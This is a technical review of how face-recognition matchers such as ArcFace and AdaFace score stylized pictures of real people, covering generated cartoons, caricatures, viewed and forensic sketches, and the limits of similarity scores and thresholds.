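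The AUROC of 0.870 makes that last result look better than it is, because AUROC counts outscoring an ordinary stranger the same as outscoring a near-double. A cartoon that scores higher than 95 of 100 strangers contributes 0.95 to the average, but a check set to allow one false match in a hundred still misses it, because five strangers score higher. A likeness usually outscores a randomly chosen stranger, but it does so much less often against the most similar strangers, who matter most when a check searches a long watchlist. AdaFace has a slightly higher AUROC than ArcFace on these pictures but accepts fewer of the likenesses.

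Results for AntelopeV2, a version of ArcFace that Yun and colleagues describe as common in practical systems, show that the two failures are separate. On unseen people, its TPR at a 1% FPR was 0.776, close to the 0.765 of the version in the tables. But its accuracy at a threshold of 0.4 was 0.787, which implies that it accepted 57% of the likenesses, compared with 45% for the other version. Two versions of one matcher can rank faces about equally well but give them quite different scores, so a threshold that works for one may not suit the other.

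Yun and colleagues also tested the unseen people at lower FPRs. ArcFace's TPR fell to 0.705 at one false match in 1,000 and 0.653 at one in 10,000, while AdaFace's was 0.718 at both. The benchmark has too few different-person pairs for unseen people (under 2,000) to measure the stricter rate reliably. In a sample that small, one in 10,000 means no false matches, and a matcher with none in about 1,775 attempts could easily have a true rate of one in 1,000.

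### Generators that start from a face matcher

ArcFace's TPR halved between the unseen people and the unseen generators. One possible reason is that the first three generators take the person's identity from face-recognition software. The IP-Adapter variant in the study, IP-Adapter-FaceID, feeds features from a face-recognition model into the generator. *When Few Steps Are Enough* (Zheng, 2026) reports that InfiniteYou does the same with ArcFace embeddings and that InstantID relies on a face encoder. These generators receive roughly the information that a matcher extracts from a face, so their pictures may preserve the cues the matcher measures even when they lose others that people rely on. MTG and Flux.2 are not built around a face matcher. If this explanation is right, the results for the first three generators overstate how well ArcFace recognizes people in cartoons in general, and the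 results for the other two are a better estimate.

Yun and colleagues did not test that inference, but Zheng's experiments offer some support. He used InfiniteYou to make anime illustrations of ten people and compared them with the source photographs using ArcFace. The generator builds a picture from noise in steps, and at the default of 28 steps the average similarity was 0.589. Realistic pictures of 28 people from the same generator, set at a beach, in a suit or as plain portraits, averaged 0.587. The two groups of people differed, but turning a face into anime apparently did not reduce similarity.

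For comparison, *MYSTIQUE* (2026), which presents a method for transferring one person's facial identity to another's performance, gives a score of 0.677 for different real photographs of the same person. The anime pictures scored not far below that.

When Zheng reduced the influence of the ArcFace embedding to a quarter, the average similarity of the anime pictures dropped to 0.081, about the level expected for strangers. Nearly all of the score therefore came from the embedding given to the generator. Viewers didn't judge these pictures, and the weakly guided ones probably didn't look like the person either, so the experiment can't show that ArcFace's scores for the more strongly guided ones were too high. It does show that a high score can reflect little more than the generator reproducing its input.

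A result in *AIFR* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is consistent with this. They tested ArcFace on two kinds of generated portrait, realistic ones with added makeup and anime ones drawn by InstantID at three strengths. At a false positive rate of one in 10,000, ArcFace accepted 66.1% of same-person pairs on average and 56.75% in the makeup setting. If the average gives the two kinds equal weight, it accepted about 75% of the anime pairs. One would normally expect anime to be much harder than makeup. The portraits came from different photo collections and different generators, which may account for some of the difference, but InstantID's reliance on a face encoder would also help to explain it.

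In Yun and colleagues' comparison, the AUROC of general image models rose on the new generators' pictures, from 0.812 to 0.828 for CLIP and from 0.812 to 0.861 for SigLIP2, although both accepted slightly fewer likenesses at a 1% FPR. This suggests that the new pictures weren't simply poorer likenesses, since those should have been harder for general image models too. Whatever made the pictures harder seems to have affected face matchers in particular. However, an editor such as Flux.2 can keep the photograph's hair, clothes and background, which may have helped the general image models.

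AdaFace did slightly better than ArcFace on the first three generators' pictures, but it should have done worse if those generators favoured ArcFace specifically. The explanation has to be broader, namely that these generators preserve the cues that face matchers share. This is possible because AdaFace and ArcFace were trained on the same photographs.

The strongest evidence against the explanation comes from painterly images. In *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a dozen programs redraw 20 photographs of faces in the style of 80 painted faces, 40 from WikiArt, an online art collection, and 40 from MetFaces, a set of faces cropped from museum works. Two of the programs, FLUX.2-dev and Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit, were general editors that took the style from a written description. FLUX.2-dev is from the same family as the Flux.2 in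 Yun and colleagues' test. ArcFace's average similarity between photograph and result was 0.59 and 0.62 for FLUX.2-dev on the two sets of paintings, and 0.57 and 0.63 for Qwen-Image-Edit.

Those averages exceed even the strictest of the usual thresholds, and neither editor depends on a face matcher. Yet in Yun and colleagues' test, ArcFace accepted only about 3 of the 489 likenesses from MTG and Flux.2 at the most lenient threshold, 0.3. Style is a likely reason for the difference. Painted portraits in museums usually have human proportions, but cartoon styles often change them, and a matcher's alignment step can't undo that. The amount of stylization may also matter, since Li and colleagues complain that general editors sometimes barely apply the style and sometimes erase the person.

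Both the generator and the style therefore probably affect the score, and the published figures don't show how much each contributes. Yun and colleagues' result for unseen generators also pools MTG with Flux.2, so one of them could account for more of the misses than the other. A fairer test would have every generator draw the same people in the same styles, have viewers confirm the likenesses, and report each generator separately. Until somebody does this, ArcFace's 37% shows what can go wrong with a new generator, but it can't be used as an estimate for every generator that works without a face matcher.

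The size of the face in the source picture matters too. In *Training-Free Identity Preservation in Stylized Image Generation Using Diffusion Models*, Rezaei, Hajikazem and colleagues (2025) grouped photographs by how much of the frame the face filled and stylized them with an existing method, InstantStyle-Plus. They used a face matcher trained on photographs to compare each face before and after stylization.

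| Share of the picture filled by the face | Anime | Comic | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 10–20% | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Over 20% | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Within each row, the style changes the average similarity by at most 0.13, while a larger face raises it by about 0.5. The generator causes at least part of the small faces' low scores. When Rezaei and colleagues gave it enlarged and sharpened copies of those faces, the same matcher's scores rose to 0.32 for anime, 0.38 for comics and 0.58 for sketches. Nobody asked viewers whether the small faces still looked like the people, so some of the low scores may be correct. Yun and colleagues used portraits, so their results are weak evidence about cartoons of crowds or groups of friends.

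### Similarity as a measure of stylization

Researchers who develop stylization methods often report the average similarity between photograph and result as evidence that their method keeps the person recognizable. These scores are a misleading measure of how well a matcher handles cartoons, because the easiest way to score high is to change the photograph very little, and a program that returned it unchanged would score a perfect 1.

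Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Advancing Facial Stylization Through Semantic Preservation Constraint and Pseudo-Paired Supervision*, compared their method with seven others. They used ArcFace to calculate an identity distance, which is normally one minus the similarity. Fifty volunteers also rated pictures from each method from 0 to 5, both for quality and for fidelity to the source photograph. One of the seven other methods, a style-transfer method from 2024, is also called StyleID but is unrelated to Yun and colleagues' matcher. It appears in the table as StyleID-2024.

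| Method | Distance, anime | Distance, illustration | Distance, cartoon | Fidelity rating, anime | Quality rating, anime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleID-2024 | 0.253 | 0.157 | 0.180 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| InST | 0.400 | 0.512 | 0.481 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| NTC | 0.452 | 0.452 | 0.452 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| New method, fixed style | 0.853 | 0.768 | 0.728 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| New method, style from an example picture | 0.906 | 0.758 | 0.721 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
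| Toonify | 0.909 | 0.781 | 0.846 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| UI2I-style | 0.958 | 0.846 | 0.787 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| DualStyleGAN | 0.961 | 0.839 | 0.790 | 3.8 | 4.0 |

StyleID-2024's distance of 0.253 for anime corresponds to a similarity of about 0.75, higher than the 0.677 that *MYSTIQUE* reports for real photographs of the same person. By ArcFace's measure, its "anime" pictures were closer to their sources than a second photograph of the person typically is. Lu and Zhou found them almost identical to the input apart from colour and fine texture. They had an interest in saying so, but the volunteers also rated the quality of these anime pictures at only 2.2 out of 5.

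The new method with an example picture got the same fidelity rating, 4.0, with a similarity of only about 0.09. A check with any of the usual thresholds would reject an average picture from this method and accept one from StyleID-2024, although the volunteers rated both equally faithful. Lu and Zhou trained their method partly with an ArcFace comparison, which should have raised its similarity score.

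Fidelity isn't quite the same as likeness, since a viewer can rate a face highly for its hairstyle or head position even if it looks like somebody else. The ratings are also rough. NTC's distance is the same in all three styles, which suggests that it produced the same pictures each time, simplifying the photographs without aiming at any particular style. Its fidelity ratings still varied between 3.8 and 4.0, so differences of that size probably mean nothing. The gap between 4.0 and UI2I-style's 2.9 is more convincing. UI2I-style also has one of the largest distances, so ArcFace's scores and the volunteers' ratings agree to some extent. They disagree mainly where a method changes the face a lot but volunteers still rate it as faithful.

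In Li and colleagues' own method, Stylus, the developers' settings affect the similarity score. Stylus starts from a blend of photograph and painting, and the researchers set the photograph's share to 90%. It achieved the best ArcFace similarity in their main comparison, about 0.88 for the WikiArt paintings. They acknowledge that two competitors stylized those pictures more strongly and changed the faces more. When they increased a second setting, which controls how much of the painting's style enters the picture, the similarity fell steadily. A ranking of methods by similarity alone therefore partly reflects how strongly each one was set to stylize.

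Scores from separate studies are even less comparable. InST's average ArcFace similarity was about 0.5 to 0.6 in Lu and Zhou's experiments but less than 0.2 in those of Li and colleagues. The photographs, target styles and settings all differed, so it is less surprising that two studies of Flux.2 also reached such different results.

The same ambiguity affects decisions about when a generator should stop. In Zheng's anime test, the average ArcFace similarity reached 0.615 after 8 steps and fell to 0.589 by step 28, while image sharpness more than doubled. He concludes that identity forms early and that later steps mainly refine the image. But the small decline could mean that the likeness weakened or that the pictures became more like anime, and the score doesn't show which. With only ten people, it could also be noise. Zheng calls the score imperfect under strong stylization and suggests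 adding human judgments.

Developers originally trained JoJoGAN, a stylization method that learns a style from a single example, to maximize the ArcFace score so that it would preserve the person's identity. Yun and colleagues retrained it with their own matcher in place of ArcFace. The ArcFace version kept traces of photographic texture and sometimes drew teeth unnaturally. When 15 people compared 20 pairs of pictures, about 90% of their choices favoured the version without ArcFace as the better likeness. The study was small, and the researchers had an interest in their own matcher doing well. The result is still plausible, because ArcFace gives a higher score to anything that makes a face numerically closer to its photograph, including skin texture that doesn't belong in a drawing.

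*MYSTIQUE* warns of a related bias that favours methods trained with an identity loss from the matcher that later scores them. A developer can avoid this bias by training with one matcher and testing with another, although two matchers trained on similar photographs may make the same errors.

Asking viewers instead also has problems. In *MYSTIQUE*'s study, the raters' agreement beyond chance was only 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 87% of trials, they chose the same picture as the better likeness and the more realistic one, so some raters may have been choosing the better-looking picture both times. That would matter even more for cartoons, which vary so much in how well they are drawn, so a study of likeness should pair pictures of similar quality.

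## Caricatures and exaggerated features

A caricature exaggerates whatever distinguishes a particular face from an average one, so the change depends on the person, whereas styles such as anime change every face in roughly the same way. Exaggeration could help a matcher, because it keeps the distinguishing features and enlarges them. In an idealized calculation, it at least does not make matching harder.

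Suppose a list of measurements *x* describes a face, and *m* is the same list for the average face. The difference *x* − *m* contains everything distinctive about the face, and a caricature multiplies it by a factor *k* greater than 1:

$$x' = m + k(x-m)$$

A face can be described as a list of numbers, and psychologists call the space of all such lists *face space*. Multiplying a face's differences from the average face by a factor *k* greater than 1 produces a caricature. A *k* of 1.5 exaggerates those differences by 50%. A *k* between 0 and 1 moves the face towards the average and produces an *anticaricature*.

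To compare the caricature with some other face *y*, take the cosine similarity and measure both faces from *m*:

$$\frac{k(x-m)\cdot(y-m)}{\|k(x-m)\|\,\|y-m\|}=\frac{(x-m)\cdot(y-m)}{\|x-m\|\,\|y-m\|}$$

The factor *k* cancels, so the caricature and the original face get the same score when compared with any person. In an invented example, the average face has eyes 62 mm apart, a nose 50 mm long and a mouth 50 mm wide. Clara has a long nose and Diane has a small mouth.

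| Face | Eyes, nose, mouth (mm) | Difference from average | Cosine with Clara | Cosine with Diane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 64, 56, 47 | (2, 6, −3) | 1 | 0.82 |
| Diane | 64, 53, 44 | (2, 3, −6) | 0.82 | 1 |
| Clara with every difference doubled | 66, 62, 44 | (4, 12, −6) | 1 | 0.82 |
| Clara with only the mouth exaggerated | 64, 56, 38 | (2, 6, −12) | 0.80 | 0.99 |

Doubling every difference leaves both cosines unchanged. The result depends on using angles and on measuring from the average face. In straight-line distance, Clara's caricature is 7 mm from her real face, while Diane's face is only about 4 mm from it. Measured from zero, Clara's and Diane's faces have a cosine above 0.999, since all human faces have broadly similar measurements.

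In the last row, the artist has exaggerated only one of Clara's features, making her slightly small mouth tiny. The drawing now points almost exactly in Diane's direction, so even an ideal matcher searching a watchlist would return Diane.

Artists exaggerate some parts of a face more than others. In *CariGANs*, Cao, Liao and Yuan (2018) built a program that turns photographs into caricatures. They described each face by 63 points and penalized the program for changing the direction of a face's difference from the average, measured by cosine. Multiplying all the differences by 2 or 3 leaves the direction unchanged, but the resulting faces looked poor. The program therefore also had to learn from 8,451 hand-drawn caricatures how much artists change each part of the face.

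### How well people recognize caricatures

People can sometimes recognize a caricature faster than an accurate drawing, an effect psychologists call the caricature advantage. *Identification and Ratings of Caricatures* (Rhodes, Brennan and Carey, 1987) was an early test of it. The study used a program by Brennan that traces a photograph as 37 lines, compares the tracing with an average face and exaggerates all the differences by a chosen percentage. Twenty graduate students tried to name 18 members of Stanford's psychology department, whom they knew, from these drawings. Each student saw six faces exaggerated by 50%, six accurate tracings and six anticaricatures, which were moved 50% towards the average face.

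| Drawing | Correctly named | Average time for correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Caricature | 33% | 3.2 seconds |
| Accurate tracing | 38% | 6.4 seconds |
| Anticaricature | 27% | 12.3 seconds |

The students named caricatures in half the time, but the differences in accuracy were small enough to be chance. The times are also less reliable than they look, because a typical student named only about two of the six faces in each group, leaving very few answers to time. The tracings had no shading, hair colour or skin texture, and even the accurate ones were hard to identify.

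The same students then chose the best likeness from seven versions of each face. Their choices averaged an exaggeration of about 16%, though none of the versions was exaggerated by that amount. The two nearest, the accurate drawing and one exaggerated by 25%, received similar ratings.

People seem to prefer exaggerated drawings only when they know the face. Rhodes and colleagues showed photographs of the same people to 20 students who did not know them, and these students rated the accurate tracings highest, at 4.1 out of 7. The 25% caricatures scored 3.3, slightly below the anticaricatures. Strangers who label test pictures, as in Yun and colleagues' study, may therefore reject a caricature that people who know the subject consider an excellent likeness.

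Later studies support a weaker version of the advantage. In three experiments with line drawings and photographs, *Facial Distinctiveness and the Power of Caricatures* found that people recognized caricatures at least as accurately as undistorted images and better than anticaricatures. The benefit varied from face to face but was no greater for faces that were already distinctive. A 1992 study by Mauro and Kubovy was among those that found a reverse effect, in which people who had become familiar with a caricature were better at recognizing the real face.

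The results for likeness are less consistent. In *Perception and Recognition of Photographic Quality Facial Caricatures*, Benson and Perrett (1991) extended Brennan's method to photographs by warping pictures of seven famous people to exaggerate their features by 16, 32 and 48%. Participants in *The Caricaturing and Prototype Effect on Famous Face Identification*, which used photographs of famous faces exaggerated by 30 and 60%, did not consider the caricatures better likenesses. Those exaggerations may have been too large, since the preferred amount in the Stanford study was about 16%. Photographs also contain the skin, hair and shading that the tracings lacked, which leaves less for exaggeration to add.

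Psychologists disagree about what causes the advantage. Rhodes, Carey and colleagues (1998), in *Coding spatial variations in faces and simple shapes*, describe two possibilities. People may remember how a face differs from the average, or they may remember its measurements without reference to any average. A caricature could help in either case because it differs more from most other faces, which makes it harder to confuse with them.

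These experiments applied one factor to the whole face, so they provide little evidence about caricatures by artists. Cao and colleagues tested artists' caricatures as well as ones made by their own program and by four general image-conversion methods. Viewers saw a caricature and were asked to pick the person from five photographs. The other four photographs showed people of the same sex and similar age, all with glasses or all without, to match the person. Viewers therefore could not succeed on coarse cues alone, whereas in Yun and colleagues' forced-choice test they could. Each question received 28 answers.

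Viewers recognized the artists' caricatures most often. They did slightly worse with pictures from the CycleGAN method and from Cao and colleagues' own program, even though the CycleGAN pictures were close to photographs. The researchers were surprised and guessed that professional artists are good at picking out the features that identify a person. That is plausible, but artists mostly draw celebrities, and some viewers may have recognized them from memory. The study also used just ten questions per method, so a few easy faces could have changed the order.

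### Exaggerated heads and the embedding

A face matcher computes the embedding through many nonlinear layers, and its training does not require that doubling a face's differences from the average leave the embedding's direction unchanged. How much the direction changes must therefore be measured experimentally.

Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) ran a controlled test in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*. They took laser scans of 140 heads and applied the face-space formula with *k* set to 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. They rendered each version from five viewpoints under two kinds of lighting, which gave 7,000 images. They ran these images through two matchers trained on photographs, the larger on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people and the smaller on about 494,000 images of 10,575 people. They paired different people only with others of the same gender, which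 made the test harder.

The matchers did better at some strengths than at others. In the ideal calculation they would do equally well at all of them, because a face keeps its direction even when it is very close to the average. A simple model shows why they didn't. Suppose an embedding is the sum of an identity part of length *k* and a pose and lighting part whose length is always 0.5. Suppose also that all these parts are at right angles to one another, whether they are the identity parts of different people, the parts for different poses, or one of each. The similarity is then *k*²/(*k*² + 0.25) for one person in two poses and 0.25/(*k*² + 0.25) for two people in the same pose. The last two columns of the table come from this model, and the AUROCs are Hill and colleagues' measurements.

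| Identity strength (*k*) | AUROC, larger matcher | AUROC, smaller matcher | Model: one person, two poses | Model: two people, one pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.735 | 0.673 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.979 | 0.911 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.999 | 0.983 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 125% | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

When the identity part of a face's embedding is small, pose determines which pictures have similar embeddings. Hill and colleagues saw this in the larger matcher, where the faces with the weakest identity part formed clusters of different people who shared gender, viewpoint and type of lighting. As the identity part grows, the embeddings of different people move apart. Exaggeration mainly lowered the similarity between different people and only slightly raised the similarity between pictures of the same person. The larger matcher also gave a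 caricature and its original nearly the same score as two copies of the original, so the exaggeration had barely changed the embedding's direction.

Hill and colleagues conclude that caricaturing improves a matcher's accuracy, but they give little evidence that caricatures are matched more accurately than real faces. The larger matcher already scored 1.000 on the real faces, and the smaller one rose only from 0.996 to 0.998 with caricatures. Most of the improvement in the table comes from turning a nearly average face back into a real one.

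The caricatures were also mild and uniform. The highest strength was 125%, half the exaggeration in the Stanford naming test, and the formula exaggerated every part of the head, including the skin's colouring, by the same factor. The images were still renderings of a solid head with natural shading. The test shows that matchers can tolerate a small, even exaggeration, but it didn't cover drawings with features such as a nose three times too long.

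### Alignment of hand-drawn caricatures

*WebCaricature* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2017) presents a dataset of 6,042 caricatures and 5,974 photographs of 252 celebrities, mostly from Google image searches and Pinterest. Each person has between 1 and 114 caricatures. The researchers marked 17 landmarks on every caricature by hand, including the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose, and points around the mouth and along the outline of the face.

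They used these landmarks to test how alignment affects the result. In one method, they rotated and scaled each face until the eyes were level and 75 pixels apart, then cut out a frame that reached 70 pixels above the eyes and 130 below. In another, they drew a box around the outline of the face, enlarged it by a fifth and resized its contents to the same frame. In a third, they cut out a small square around each landmark instead of the whole face, so that the matcher compared nose with nose and mouth with mouth wherever the artist had put them.

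The researchers combined these methods with two ways of describing a picture. VGG-Face, published in 2015, is a neural network trained on photographs of faces. SIFT is an older technique that uses hand-written rules to summarize the edges in each part of an image.

| Description | Alignment | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | Eyes | 21.4% | 40.3% | 0.896 |
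| VGG-Face | Outline of the face | 28.4% | 55.5% | 0.946 |
| SIFT | Eyes | 2.8% | 10.5% | 0.738 |
| SIFT | Outline of the face | 3.0% | 9.2% | 0.720 |
| SIFT | Squares around landmarks | 4.7% | 15.4% | 0.777 |

Changing the alignment alone raised VGG-Face's true positive rate from 40% to 56% at a false positive rate of 1%. Aligning by the eyes can push parts of a caricature out of the frame. For example, if a normal photograph is scaled so that the eyes are 75 pixels apart, the mouth might be 80 pixels below them. If an artist draws the eyes half as far apart and changes nothing else, the same scaling doubles the size of the whole face and puts the mouth 160 pixels below the eyes, outside the frame. Huo and colleagues suggest that lost chins and mouths may explain the difference in VGG-Face's results.

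Another possible explanation is that the outline method suits VGG-Face better, even for photographs. The researchers didn't test it on pairs of photographs, so they can't rule this out. The outline method also removes a cue that caricaturists like to use, because fitting every face into the same frame squashes long faces and stretches wide ones.

ArcFace aligns faces by five points, which should distribute the alignment error across them. If a caricature has an enormous mouth, the best overall fit shrinks the face to bring the corners of the mouth closer to their fixed positions, which leaves the eyes too close together. A single exaggerated feature can therefore change the apparent size and position of all the others before the network processes the image. Huo and colleagues did not test this method, so how much it reduces accuracy on caricatures is unknown.

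Placing the landmarks by hand also made the task easier than it would be in an output check. A real check has to find the landmarks automatically, and it might not detect the face at all. Huo and colleagues note that exaggeration makes most existing landmark software unusable.

SIFT worked best on squares around landmarks, but a network like VGG-Face takes a whole face as input and can't use these squares directly. A related approach would warp the caricature until its landmarks match those of an average face. This would fix the alignment but also erase the exaggerated shape, leaving mainly texture and colour, which a drawing changes most.

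### Training on caricatures

In WebCaricature's search test, the system is given a caricature and must find the same person among photographs of 126 people, half of those in the dataset, with one photograph each. With faces aligned by the outline, VGG-Face ranked the right person first in 50% of searches. Adding KCSR, a step that Huo and colleagues trained on named caricatures and photographs to make the two kinds of picture comparable, raised this to 55%. Guessing would succeed in under 1% of searches, so the embeddings kept a good deal of identifying information. But 126 celebrities would be a short watchlist, and the right person was always on it.

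Ming, Burie and Luqman (2020), in *Cross-modal Multi-task Learning for Graphic Recognition of Caricature Face*, got much better results by training a network on both caricatures and photographs. They took a network already trained on photographs and trained it on three tasks at once: naming the person in a caricature, naming the person in a photograph, and deciding whether a caricature and a photograph match. During training, the system automatically gave more weight to whichever task the network was doing worst at, usually caricature recognition.

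| Method on WebCaricature | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | Right person ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face with KCSR | 39.1% | 65.8% | 55.4% |
| Ming and colleagues' network | 45.8% | 83.2% | 87.3% |

The improvement is large in searches but shrinks as the permitted FPR falls. At an FPR of 0.1%, the network missed more than half the caricatures, and a check with thousands of names would need an even lower FPR. Ming and colleagues report a larger gain at 0.1%, from 34.9% to 45.8%, because they compare their network with a version of VGG-Face whose developers could not use people's names in training. Their own network did use names, so the 39.1% in the table is the fairer baseline.

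They also used CaVI, Garg and colleagues' dataset of 5,091 caricatures and 6,427 photographs of 205 people. They trained one network only on photographs and another of the same design only on caricatures, then tested each on identifying the people in both kinds of picture.

| Training pictures | Correct on photographs | Correct on caricatures |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 98.1% | 53.6% |
| Caricatures | 41.8% | 78.2% |

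Both networks did far worse on the kind of picture they had not trained on. Each chose among people it had learned to name, so the figures don't translate into a TPR for an output check, but they roughly show how much recognition suffers between photograph and caricature. Some of the loss has causes other than exaggeration, because artists' drawings differ from photographs in texture and colour as well as in shape, and neither dataset separates these changes. To measure the effect of exaggeration alone, a tester could have artists draw each person twice in the same style, once accurately and once as a caricature.

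When trained on all three tasks, Ming and colleagues' network correctly judged whether a caricature and a photograph in CaVI showed the same person in 94.9% of cases, compared with 91.1% for Garg and colleagues' system. The two were nearly equal at naming the people in caricatures, at 85.6% and 85.1%, and one variant of Garg and colleagues' system reached 86.0%.

Ming and colleagues also published a selection of their network's mistakes. In the false matches, the caricature and the photograph showed different people with a similar pose, expression or hairstyle. The simple model above predicts this for pose, because if the matcher picks up little of a drawing's identity, the score depends on whatever else the pictures have in common. The missed matches were more varied. The researchers suspect that extreme exaggeration is the main cause, and note that people can still recognize some of these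 faces from small details. They did not count how often each kind of error occurred, so their work does not show what share of false matches comes from pose or hair.

If shared poses and expressions cause many of the false matches, a check could compare each caricature with several photographs of every person on the watchlist, taken from different angles and with different expressions. A stranger's grin might match one photograph by chance but would be less likely to match most of them. Hair would need separate attention, because many people wear theirs the same way in every photograph.

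## Sketches and painted portraits by human artists

Face-matching software can fail on a drawing because the artist showed an identifying detail in another form, such as pencil strokes for the shadow under a cheekbone, or because the artist left the detail out. Better software can learn to interpret the strokes, but no software can recover detail that isn't in the drawing. If an artist draws two sisters so simply that the drawings are identical, software that has only the drawing must give the same answer for both.

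Police sketches help to separate failures caused by the change of medium from those caused by missing information, because artists make them under different conditions. *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Ouyang, Hospedales and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes *viewed sketches*, drawn from a photograph of the person, from *forensic sketches*, drawn from a witness's description. An artist who can see the photograph has little reason to omit much, so failures mostly come from the change of medium. A forensic sketch also lacks whatever the witness didn't notice, forgot or couldn't put into words. Ouyang and colleagues therefore treat accuracy on viewed sketches as an upper limit for forensic ones.

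Generated pictures can resemble either kind. A generator that receives a photograph is in much the same position as an artist making a viewed sketch. One that receives only a name depends on what it retained from training, which may be very little. The Flux generators, for example, drew generic women for Casey Wilson.

### Matching sketches with photographs

Ouyang and colleagues sort the matching methods into three groups. *Synthesis* turns the sketch into a photograph, or the photograph into a sketch, and then compares two pictures of the same kind. *Feature design* describes both pictures by something that the medium changes little, such as the direction of edges. *Projection* learns how to convert sketches and photographs into a common space in which two pictures of one person lie close together. One formula covers most of these methods:

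$$\text{score}=M\big(W_s F(s),\; W_p F(p)\big)$$

Here *F* extracts features from the sketch *s* and the photograph *p*, *W*ₛ and *W*ₚ are the conversions into the common space, and *M* compares the results. Feature-design methods improve *F*, while projection methods learn *W*ₛ and *W*ₚ.

Klare and Jain's method from 2010 compares images only with others of the same kind, sketches with sketches and photographs with photographs, and then compares the resulting distances. Suppose a database holds a sketch and a photograph of each of three people. A new sketch is at distances of 2, 5 and 9 from their sketches. One suspect's photograph is at distances of 2, 6 and 9 from their photographs, and another suspect's is at 7, 3 and 4. The first suspect is the better match because those distances are closer to the new sketch's. The method assumes that people who look alike in photographs also look alike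 in sketches, which is true only if the artist recorded what makes them look alike.

All three approaches worked very well on viewed sketches. The usual test set, CUFS, pairs 606 sketches with the photographs the artists copied. In tests on 300 people, a synthesis method from 2009 ranked the right photograph first 96.3% of the time, compared with 96.5% for Klare and Jain's method and 97.9% for a direct comparison of edge features. A feature method from 2012 reached 100%.

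These tests were easier than they sound because the right answer was the photograph the artist had copied, with the same pose, expression and hair. Ouyang and colleagues describe a 2012 study in which Choi and colleagues slightly modified a method for ordinary photographs, also got a perfect score on CUFS, and concluded that such sets were unrealistically easy. Another method scored 94.1% on CUFS but 78.6% on viewed sketches of photographs from more varied sources, even though that test had fewer people. An output check usually has to rely on photographs of a person other than the one the user gave the generator, so it is unlikely to do as well as these methods did on CUFS.

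Synthesis, or turning a sketch into a photograph, can make a large difference when the drawing omits little. *Convolutional Sketch Inversion* (2016) describes a neural network that does this. A program had computed the sketches from photographs, so they didn't depend on an artist's memory or judgment. The researchers searched for each face among more than 11,000 photographs, first with the sketch and then with the network's reconstruction.

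| Type of sketch | Identified from the sketch | Identified from the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 81.1% | 99.8% |
| Greyscale | 1.4% | 73.8% |
| Colour | 2.4% | 82.3% |

The network received only the sketch, so unless it had seen these faces in training, the sketch must already have contained the identifying details, but the matcher couldn't use them. Before reconstruction, the line sketches were by far the easiest to match, even though they seem to contain the least information. So how much a drawing seems to leave out is a poor guide to how well a matcher will handle it.

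Portraits by human artists are harder to handle because different artists draw the same person differently, whereas a network can learn to reverse one fixed program. Ouyang and colleagues also note that synthesis had worked only on viewed sketches, and they doubt it would work on forensic ones.

### Sketches from a witness's memory

Klare and colleagues ran the first large test on forensic sketches in 2011. They used 159 sketches of people whom police later identified, and added about 10,000 police photographs to the search. Ouyang and colleagues report a success rate of about 15% for this test, but don't state how high the right person had to rank to count as a success.

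*Sparse Graphical Representation based Discriminant Analysis for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2016) reports a test on 56 people, again with 10,000 extra photographs. The right person was among the first 50 results in 54.6% of searches, compared with about 0.5% for guessing, so the sketches preserved some identifying features. A list of 50 suspects might help a detective, but an output check that returned 50 names for every cartoon would not be useful.

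Memory doesn't explain the whole drop from the results on viewed sketches. The forensic searches also covered over 30 times as many photographs, and the artist had not drawn from the police photograph. However, the 2016 test may have been easier because its extra photographs came from LFW, which consists mostly of news pictures. These may be easy to tell apart from police photographs.

An artist draws a *semi-forensic* sketch from their own memory of a photograph, so forgetting affects the sketch but no witness is involved. According to *Graphical Representation for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2015), a method trained on semi-forensic sketches did better on forensic sketches than a method trained on viewed sketches. A matcher can apparently learn something about how memory typically distorts faces, but training can't restore what a particular witness forgot.

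Many police forces use software that assembles a face from ready-made parts, which limits the detail further. If none of the available noses is right, the operator has to choose a wrong one. *Graphical Representation for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* cites tests that compared individual features of faces made with one such program, Identi-Kit, and found the right person among the first 50 results in fewer than 5% of searches. Klum, Han and colleagues, in *Sketch to Photo Matching*, also found that commercial face matchers performed poorly when they searched more than 100,000 police photographs for matches to such composites.

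These results are at least about a decade old, and current networks would probably handle the change of medium better. Researchers have since tried to make up for the shortage of sketches by generating more. *TeLL Me what you cant see* (2025) cites one such method, CLIP4Sketch, from 2024.

### Current matchers on artists' drawings

Yun and colleagues tested current matchers on SKSF-A, a collection in which artists drew each person in seven styles. Each drawing is paired with a photograph, so the drawings are probably viewed sketches. The labels come from that pairing, not from viewers' judgments, so some drawings may be poor likenesses.

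| Matcher | TPR at 1% FPR | Accuracy at 0.3 | Accuracy at 0.4 | Accuracy at 0.5 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.619 | 0.680 | 0.535 | 0.506 | 0.936 |
| AdaFace | 0.699 | 0.618 | 0.536 | 0.503 | 0.958 |
| CLIP | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.506 | 0.578 | 0.942 |

If half the pairs show the same person, as the results suggest, ArcFace's accuracy of 0.535 at the usual threshold of 0.4 means that it accepted only about 7% of the same-person pairs. It accepted 62% when the threshold was adjusted to give a 1% FPR. The usual threshold therefore causes more of the misses (55% of the same-person pairs) than poor ranking does (38%). ArcFace accepted 45% of the same-person pairs at 0.4 for generated cartoons of unseen people, so the scores for artists' drawings are much lower, even though the ranking is almost as good.

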